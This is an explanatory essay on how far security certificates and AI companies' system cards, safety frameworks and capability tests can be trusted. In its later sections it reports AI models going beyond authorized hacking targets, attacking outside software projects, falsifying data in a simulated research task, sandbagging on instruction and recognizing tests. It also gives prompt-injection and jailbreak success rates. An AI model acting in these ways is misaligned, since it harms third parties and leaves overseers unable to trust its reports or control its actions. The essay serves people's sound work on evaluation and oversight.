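Better scanners would not help with flaws that the standard itself permits. Stevens and colleagues read three American standards line by line: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, the payment card standard, and one of the security standards for the electric grid. They assumed that an organization followed the text to the letter and did nothing more. All four compliance experts who worked with the team had seen auditors use such documents as checklists, which supports this assumption.

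The team found 148 problems, among them vague duties, outdated technology and tasks with no deadline or responsible person. They asked the experts to judge 49 of them, chosen to favor the most serious. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, called ten plausible and rejected three.

Thirty-five of the 36 confirmed problems were in the tax and card standards. The expert on the electric grid, who had helped write many of its standards, confirmed only one of nine problems and pointed out that companion documents strengthen the defenses. The study had only one or two experts for each standard, so it can show that the gaps are real but not how often they lead to a breach. Many organizations do more than the rules require. For instance, New York City's cyber defense agency closes a gap in the tax rules by encrypting whole tax records. A later paper, *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu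 and colleagues, 2022), studied such additions. A compliant organization can therefore be well protected, but a customer cannot tell from the certificate whether it does more than the minimum.

### Target's certificate and its breach

Auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with the card standard in September 2013. Attackers broke in that November and stole the details of 40 million payment cards. According to staff of the US Senate's commerce committee, who reconstructed the attack from public reports in 2014, the intruders apparently got in with credentials stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor. They then moved from less sensitive parts of the network to the systems that handled customers' data. Stevens and colleagues later warned about this kind of movement when they criticized the card standard's narrow scope. They report that the drafters of version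 4 adopted their recommendation on it.

The card industry's answer to cases like this is that compliance lapsed after the audit, which may be true. Verizon, which investigates card breaches, reported in 2018 that none of the breached organizations it had examined since 2010 was fully compliant at the time of the breach. But investigators who arrive after a breach know where to look, and if roughly 86% of shops have a must-fix flaw, they would also find a violation at most businesses that had never been breached. Verizon's figure would be stronger evidence for the standard if similar investigations of unbreached companies had found many of them fully compliant.

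Target was breached despite being certified, so certification does not guarantee security. This one case cannot show whether certified companies are safer on average, because that requires comparing them with uncertified ones.

### Privacy seals and adverse selection

Benjamin Edelman (not Lauren Edelman, the sociologist of law) made such a comparison for websites in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009). TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

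By these tests, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. Edelman also worked out when a seal should raise a visitor's trust, and his condition amounts to a likelihood ratio above 1. His counts give the ratio directly:

> P(seal | trustworthy) = 874 ÷ 516,183 = 0.17%
>
> P(seal | untrustworthy) = 50 ÷ 13,198 = 0.38%
>
> likelihood ratio = 0.17 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.45

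A visitor who thought a site was 50% likely to be trustworthy should have lowered that estimate to about 31% on seeing the TRUSTe seal. The reason is adverse selection, which had also drawn dirtier firms into Responsible Care. TRUSTe did little to keep bad sites out, since it relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. The problem seems to have grown. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by the later tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were.

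BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required membership in a local business bureau. Three of its 287 certified sites failed, or about 1%, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. With so few failures, the difference was not statistically significant.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err toward calling sites untrustworthy. The objection has some merit, because the tests did not match TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, thought the tests captured what visitors cared about. If he was right, some seals were accurate under TRUSTe's rules but still misled visitors, who took them as a sign of good conduct in general.

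### The allegations against Delve

TRUSTe's critics accused it of lax checking. The allegations against Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining certificates, are more serious. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements while telling clients that they were fully compliant. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) identifies the certificates as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc., which also reports that several clients have announced moves to competitors.

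These are still allegations, and similar wording is weak evidence for them, because honest reports written from a template would also look alike. Test results written before the auditor had tested anything would be much stronger evidence. Customers who received the reports could not have seen the tests or known when they took place. IANS notes that if the certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

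### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The best evidence in favor of certificates comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed scheme launched in 2014. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user access, malware protection, and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organization assesses itself and submits its answers for review. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests of the organization's systems.

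Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK government, cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organizations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. The National Cyber Security Centre has since given a figure of 92%, which comes from the provider of the free insurance bundled with the certificate. In a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the cybersecurity minister said that such data could "now prove" that the scheme works.

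The data do not prove that certification improves security, because the certified organizations may already have been more careful. In a survey by Pye Tait Consulting, certified organizations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. They rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organizations that had never held a certificate, although certification itself may have raised their concern. They are also an unusual group. The Record reported that fewer than 1% of eligible organizations held a certificate in early 2024.

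An invented example shows how much selection could explain. Suppose that 1% of careful organizations and 10% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that certification changes nothing. If all certified organizations are careful and half of the uncertified ones are, the claim rates are 1% and 5.5%, so certified organizations make 82% fewer claims. If only 80% of certified organizations are careful, their claim rate rises to 2.8%, and they make 49% fewer claims. In this example, selection can produce the whole difference only if nearly every certificate holder was already careful. That is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which the most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35% of those surveyed, was that government contracts required it.

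Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, while none were mitigated without them. Selection cannot account for that result, but the result applies only to organizations that have the controls in place. The controls probably explain part of the gap in claims, but nobody has measured how much.

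Uncertainty about whether getting certified improves a company's security matters less to a customer choosing a supplier than to the government. If careful companies are more likely to hold the certificate, it is evidence of care even if getting it changed nothing. The government wants to know what would happen if more companies got certified. Requiring the certificate more widely could also make it less informative, because careless companies would then have a reason to get it too.

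### What made some certificates more informative

No study has isolated what makes a certificate informative, but Cyber Essentials, unlike the weaker schemes, requires a short list of specific technical measures. A broad standard for managing security can omit these basics. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organizations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the organizations had little reason to understate their security.

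Testing a system by attacking it can reveal faults that its owners don't know about. According to a favorable case study, the lighting manufacturer Marl International believed after its self-assessment that it met about 90% of the Cyber Essentials requirements. The outside assessment for the Plus certificate then found things that "weren't quite right", and the company fixed them. Such tests can still miss faults if the tester isn't skilled enough, as when the scanners missed both vulnerable login pages.

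A defined scope helps only if the reader knows what it excludes. Cyber Essentials addresses common attacks from the internet, and the evaluation states that the scheme does not address advanced, targeted ones, so a hospital worried about those would need other evidence. Target's customers had no comparable way to know which parts of its network the auditors had examined.

Applicants must also be able to fail certification or lose it. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints about its members from January 2003 onward, and Edelman found that it had required no changes in response. Like many certifiers, it earned a fee only when it granted a seal. BBBOnLine's stricter process was slow and had produced only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants. Strict certification may therefore be hard to sustain when applicants can go elsewhere.

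Penalties for failing can also discourage companies from looking for faults. The electric grid's regulator can fine a company up to $1 million a day, even for violations the company finds and reports itself. The expert who advised Stevens and colleagues on the grid thought this pushed companies to do the minimum, since extra checks might uncover something they would be fined for. He proposed ending fines for self-reported problems.

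## Finding the safety claim and the test behind it

A customer who doubts a Cyber Essentials certificate can look up the five controls it covers and ask the supplier about each one. AI companies rarely give readers such a short list. A system card may contain only a few sentences claiming that a model is safe enough to release, scattered among hundreds that describe plans, working methods and test scores. Before judging the evidence, a reader has to find those sentences and work out which tests they depend on.

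### Four kinds of sentence

Most statements about risk in a safety document are promises, descriptions of procedure, test results or conclusions. A promise commits the company to future conduct. A description of procedure covers how staff work or how a safeguard operates. A test result records what a model did on a defined task, and a conclusion is the company's interpretation of the results.

The safety overview that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 contains all four within a few paragraphs. The table paraphrases one example of each.

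| Statement | Kind | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is better aligned than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol | Conclusion | Tests on which Astra behaves worse, or a flaw in the tests OpenAI used |
| In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol | Test result | A rerun with a different outcome |
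| OpenAI monitors for misaligned behavior whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers | Procedure | Tool use that the system did not monitor |
| OpenAI will keep investigating signs that Astra can evade monitoring | Promise | Very little, since OpenAI gives no date or target |

Only the test result describes something Astra did, and it only compares Astra with Sol. Astra received half as many flags, which could still be too many, and the figure leaves out any misbehavior the flagging system missed. The conclusion also covers far more than the simulation, since OpenAI's own coding tasks are a small part of what customers will ask the model to do. OpenAI supports the conclusion with other alignment tests, but six days after publication it expanded the card's account of those tests' limits, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". AI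 companies often make sweeping claims based on narrow tests, according to *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI.

Readers can easily mistake a description of procedure for a result. OpenAI writes that it knows Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) partly from a program of "rigorous" internal and external testing. This describes OpenAI's effort but not its findings. OpenAI does report a result when it gives the model's success rate against malicious instructions hidden in outside content, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI also writes that when Astra recognizes a teenager who may need support, it "is designed to" encourage contact with parents, teachers or other trusted people. That phrase describes an aim, and readers need the test scores for users under 18 to learn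 how far the developers achieved it.

A small change in the wording of a conclusion can alter what the company has to prove. For example, OpenAI explained in an update before Astra's release that a model can meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways. It may find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it may plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. Before publishing the September card, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" abilities at this level, which a company can say without having seen a model do either thing. In the card, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that Astra meets the threshold. The claim that a model does *not* meet a threshold usually needs the most support, because a model may fail a test for reasons other than a lack of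 ability.

### What frameworks commit companies to

A safety framework consists mainly of promises and procedures, so a reader should look for promises definite enough that an outsider could tell if the company broke them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised March 2026). They gave each framework between 0% and 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. A firm commitment ("we will") earned a higher score than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

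Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 51%, so the typical framework could improve a great deal without new methods. Some of the lowest scores were for provisions that would help outsiders see whether a company had accepted too much risk.

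| What the criterion asks for | Scores of the twelve frameworks |
|---|---|
| A process for discovering kinds of risk the company has not already listed | All between 0% and 10% |
| A maximum acceptable risk, stated as both probability and severity | None above 10% |
| A measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often jailbreaks succeed | None above 10% |
| Measures against losing control of a model | Median of 6% |
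| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All 0% |
| A dedicated executive risk officer | Median of 0% |

Some companies made much more definite promises about when they would run tests. Anthropic received full marks for tying its schedule to both fixed periods and changes in computing power. Naver, a South Korean internet company, received 90% for a schedule of every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Anyone who knew the test dates could check whether Naver had kept to the three months. It would be much harder to show that xAI had broken its commitment, because it says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable".

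Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored what companies wrote, not what they did. A careful company that publishes little will score too low, and a company that writes good rules but ignores them, like the decoupled organizations Meyer and Rowan described, will score too high. The scores also don't measure whether a commitment is any good. For example, a company can earn credit for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

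The ranking depends on what the assessors count. Meta (21%) came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), but the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers conduct outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. The findings about what nearly every framework lacks are more reliable, partly because the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations that readers can check.

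### How much risk a company would accept

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticizes the missing risk limits more sharply. It is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, but the series presents its authors' views, not the institute's. The paper reviews frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the five states how much risk the company would accept after its safeguards are in place, or sets out a plan for estimating that residual risk.

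Some companies say which harms they want to prevent. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But two companies could have identical frameworks, including a definition like this, and still accept very different levels of risk. One might accept a 1 in 100 chance each year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, while the other accepts only a 1 in 100,000 chance. The expected number of deaths would be 10 a year for the first company and 0.01 for the second.

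Collman and his co-authors also object that frameworks list foreseeable dangers and guard against each, which puts no limit on the danger from anything missing from the list. Anthropic's policy at the time called for a "compelling case" that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. But it left out highly persuasive AI on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough. The critics point out that not understanding a danger is no reason to think it is small.

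Collman and colleagues argue that publishing a risk figure, even a guess, lets others criticize it. They note that NASA frequently publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit would let others see if a company later relaxed its standards. These are good reasons to want a number, but they don't make the number more likely to be right. A company could still object that any figure would be a guess, and that a precise-looking guess might reassure people more than it should.

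The MIRI series suggests that companies omit the estimate because an honest one would discourage investors and lead policymakers to question whether the companies should exist at all. It offers no direct evidence of this motive, and a company that didn't know how to make the estimate would leave it out too. The series reviews versions from 2023 to early 2025, but Stelling and colleagues found the same gap in later ones. Whether frameworks reduce risk in practice is a separate question, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* treats their effect as uncertain.

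### From a conclusion back to its test

System cards make more specific claims than frameworks do, often that a model does not cross a capability threshold. To check such a claim, a reader needs the definition of the threshold, the relevant tests, the model's scores, and the score at which the company would have reached the opposite conclusion. In 2025, companies usually left out that last score.

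*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justified their conclusions about biological weapons and hacking. Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

In its card for o3, a model released in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have crossed its High threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, the point at which it can no longer register improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. These scores seem to count against OpenAI's view that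 o3 was still below the threshold, and OpenAI didn't explain that view or say what score would have changed it.

OpenAI may still have been right. A model that answers questions better than an expert may be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. One commenter on the post defended high thresholds because the tests of the time required neither long-term memory nor continuous learning. But OpenAI has not given its own defense, so readers can't evaluate it. The omission matters even when the conclusion looks correct. Google DeepMind's models scored low enough on hacking tests to suggest that they were not dangerous, but the company gave no cut-off either. Stein-Perlman also thought that many published scores were too low because testers had not done enough to bring out the models' full abilities, a problem known as weak elicitation.

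At least one card from 2026 gives readers much more information. In its September 1 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for help with *new* chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic says the model falls short because it has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgment, misjudges how reliable its own answers are, and makes mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

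One exercise matches this definition closely. Experts in biology and chemistry developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). They generally used an earlier version of the model that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

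The ratings support Anthropic's conclusion fairly directly, because a 4 describes the kind of expertise named in the threshold. But the chemists disagreed widely, and Anthropic gives no cut-off in its account of the exercise. A single 4 might have been enough to change the conclusion, or Anthropic might have treated it as an outlier.

Another exercise in the same card points partly the other way. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group asked five biologists with doctorates, each helped by experts in language models, to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist, and three had a general microbiologist. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, although the specialists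 noticed technical details that the model missed. This is weak evidence about weapons, since there were only five teams, the task was defensive and the graders saw only plans, but it makes the verdict less clear-cut than the expert ratings alone suggest. Anthropic says it holds the judgment "with some uncertainty", and it restricts access to the model's more sensitive biological abilities anyway.

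For a lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons, Anthropic prints cut-offs beside the scores:

- On two long virology tasks, it considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.
- On a set of virology questions with images, the cut-off is the human experts' average of 0.221. The model scored 0.58.
- In another test, the model designs DNA fragments that could evade the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for one of ten viruses, whereas even the lower of two concern levels requires all ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that a passing design would work biologically.

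Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities, so its safety claim is that safeguards keep the risk low. It says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold when such safeguards are already in place. Evidence for the safety claim therefore has to come from tests of the safeguards, because a virology score cannot show whether they work.

Stein-Perlman had complained that Anthropic's card for Claude 4 mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones mattered. The September card is better in this respect. But one card can't show that the industry has improved, and nobody seems to have scored the 2026 cards systematically.

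Some conclusions rely on an earlier document instead of a new test. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 argued partly by comparison with Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5, it said, was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Such an argument can be sound, and it lets testers concentrate on what has changed, but it depends on the earlier assessment being right. By September Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. Anyone relying on a comparison should therefore check whether the company still stands by the earlier assessment.

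### What a full account of a test includes

Companies can report a test in a way that lets outsiders judge it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a 28-item reporting standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but many of its items would also suit other tests.

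| Subject | What the company should report |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | The danger and type of attacker it concerns; which scores would count for or against a dangerous ability; a sample question and answer |
| Questions and grading | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed; for an automated grader, which model it was, how it worked and whether anyone checked it against people or another grader |
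| Running the model | The exact version; which safeguards were on; the prompts, tools and computing time |
| Scores | The average or best score; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions; or why there were none, and what else gives the score meaning |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it, and whether the company registered this in advance; expected performance in the near future; how long staff had to consider the results; any notable disagreement |

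Details that look minor can change what a score appears to mean. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, so o3 appeared no more capable. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that a reader who saw only the 59% scores would have missed. OpenAI had not ignored SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after OpenAI's report.

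The baseline matters as much. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

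The most useful question for an outsider is probably what would have changed the verdict. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate a good answer with an imaginary company, which tells the British and American government testing institutes in advance that it would move its model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions were met. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. A rule like this helps a reader estimate how likely an unsafe model would have been to pass, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. It also makes it harder for the company to move the cut-off after seeing the scores. The company may still change its interpretation, but it has to disclose the change.

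None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined contained such a rule. Of the 23 items that applied, at least one report fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. No report even partly met the remaining seven, which included this rule, sample questions and a full account of elicitation. Coverage varied by test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind's best result was 5 of 19.

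The researchers picked companies whose reports were among the most detailed, so typical reporting in 2025 was probably worse. But the companies wrote all three reports before the standard existed, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had been improving. Gaps are also common in published AI test results generally. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a public database, 78% of the results lack at least one detail of how the testers set up the model.

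McCaslin and colleagues' standard assesses only the quality of reporting, so a company can meet all of it and still have a dangerous model. They warn that even a fully compliant report could describe a badly flawed test, though full reporting gives outsiders a chance to notice the flaw. Samadi similarly argues that making system cards longer matters less than showing the public more clearly how the evidence supports each claim.

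### Which omissions companies can justify

Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding some of this. A detailed biology question could teach an attacker something, and a competitor could copy a good testing method. Methods also change quickly. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that readers should generally not compare its new scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. A company might reasonably hesitate to commit to a cut-off on a test it may replace within months.

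These reasons cover some of the missing items much better than others.

| Missing item | How far the reasons apply | What the company could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| A sample question | Partly: it could reveal dangerous knowledge, or end up in training data and spoil the test | One question with the sensitive parts blacked out |
| Elicitation methods | Partly: they could help attackers or competitors | A general description, with an outside body vouching for the rest |
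| What would have changed the verdict | Only against a binding rule | A provisional set of results that would signal higher risk |
| The number of questions, human scores and margins of error | Hardly at all | The figures |
| How long staff had to study the results | Hardly at all | The dates |

Publishing even one sample question can greatly help readers understand what a test measures. In its Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or reasoning and planning, abilities that would have very different implications for an attacker. OpenAI showed in 2024 that a company can publish such questions with the most sensitive parts removed. Publishing a single example also carries much less risk of spoiling the test than publishing all of it.

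When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues let a company earn credit by giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the report. This largely addresses the concern about helping attackers, and it can also protect trade secrets. But the reader has to trust that the outside body saw enough to judge.

A company has no need to keep secret the number of questions or the time its staff had to study the results. Some AI companies have allowed only hours or days for this study before a release, so the dates could reveal a rushed decision. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of the items can be reported in a few sentences. A buyer or official can therefore reasonably ask for these details, and should treat the company's conclusion as opinion until it supplies them.

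## Judging whether the test could have revealed danger

If a company reports the number of questions, the human scores, the margins of error and the dates, readers know what the testers did, but they still have to work out whether an unsafe model would also have passed. An unsafe model can pass because the testers failed to bring out what it can do, the test was too easy or measured something else, there were too few trials, or the model recognized the test. The document can contain signs of any of these problems.

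### Whether testers saw the model's full ability

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. They may try many prompts, give the model tools, let it work for longer, or repeat a task and keep the best attempt. Elicitation matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is good news for the company. Testers who stop early get a reassuringly low score, but a more patient attacker may later get much more out of the same model.

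Even the wording of a question can greatly change a test's result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from ordinary use by showing them transcripts and asking about each one. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes gave results little better than guessing on another. Using one fixed set of questions for every model would have underestimated some models' ability to recognize tests.

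Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities from testers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of that model in which Anthropic's filters flagged some prompts. Most testers connected their own software directly to the model and got refusals to flagged prompts. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead, and the company's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. A tester who overlooked the log would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. Scores affected by the filters may reflect what customers get, but they don't measure what the model could do for someone who got past the filters.

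A model could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when instructed to, though that is not evidence that it does so unprompted.

The usual sign of weak elicitation is a single score reported without the prompts, tools or number of attempts used to get it. Another is counting refusals as wrong answers. The score is more trustworthy if the company tested a version of the model without refusal training, as Anthropic did in its expert exercise on biological and chemical weapons, and if it reports what happened when testers tried harder. If the score was still rising when they stopped, it is a lower bound on the model's ability.

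### Tests that are too easy or off the point

A test that every recent model passes can't separate safe models from unsafe ones. OpenAI dropped two older tests of malicious instructions from the Astra card for this reason. Readers can often spot the problem in a results table, because all the models score close to 100%.

If an earlier model failed a test, that is a good sign that the test can reveal danger. After a security incident involving its earlier models, OpenAI built a test that planted tempting targets outside the assigned hacking task, and it chose the hardest tasks to make cheating more tempting. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on those targets 55.4% of the time. Astra never did. Sol's frequent failures show that the test can catch this kind of misbehavior.

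Astra's result still covers only a narrow situation. In its launch post, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model and reported that it went beyond the authorized target 0% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. In the system card, OpenAI cautions that the test involved two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. The card also includes a much worse result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body. AISI simulated difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as attacking open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%).

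### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A benchmark described as a safety benchmark may mainly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety, and they wanted to find out which benchmarks made this possible.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge. They combined these into one capability score for each model, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which runs from −100% (reversed order) to 100% (identical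 order).

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat refusals | −31% |
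| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

The ETHICS benchmark was about as closely correlated with general ability as the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, are with each other (81.5%). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem.

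A capable model that would behave badly can still recognize good behavior, so a high ETHICS score is weak evidence of how the model will act, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A company can also raise the score by training a larger model. The negative correlations show that larger models flattered users more and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. People benefit when a model repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever caused the improvement, but the company can't use the higher score as evidence that its safety work was responsible. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one. The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommended checking the correlations again as training methods change. In a current document,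 the warning sign is a safety score that rises in step with scores on ordinary benchmarks, especially where the test measures what a model knows and the company draws a conclusion about what it will do.

Safety tests may also fail to predict behavior in real use. In the later paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI looked at 13 cases in which a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one GPT-5 model to the next. OpenAI's standard test, which uses difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13 cases, about as well as chance.

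The researchers did better by replaying real conversations. They took conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the next reply and counted the misbehavior. This method predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases, but its estimates of exact rates were less accurate and did not reliably beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same. For one behavior, a way of gaming the training process, it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding out how a model behaves at its worst, which was their original purpose.

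### How much zero failures can prove

A company that reports no failures has shown that failures are rare, but how rare depends on the number of trials. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
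>
> p ≈ 3 ÷ n

When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.3%, so the true rate could be zero or high enough to produce about 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. After 100 clean trials, it is about 3%, or about 30,000 failures in a million.

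A result in the Astra card shows how easily a small test can miss rare behavior. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data. OpenAI reports that Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, the chance of seeing no falsification would have been about 84%. With 1,000 runs, it would still have been 18%.

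The rule of three also applies only if the trials resemble the uses the reader cares about and the grader notices every failure. Apollo's 10,000 runs provide a lot of evidence about one research task but little about any other. A thousand slight variations on one prompt count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

Attackers can also try again after failing, so a success rate for single attempts may understate a model's vulnerability. The security company Gray Swan tested whether malicious instructions hidden in outside content could take control of Astra. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a given scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

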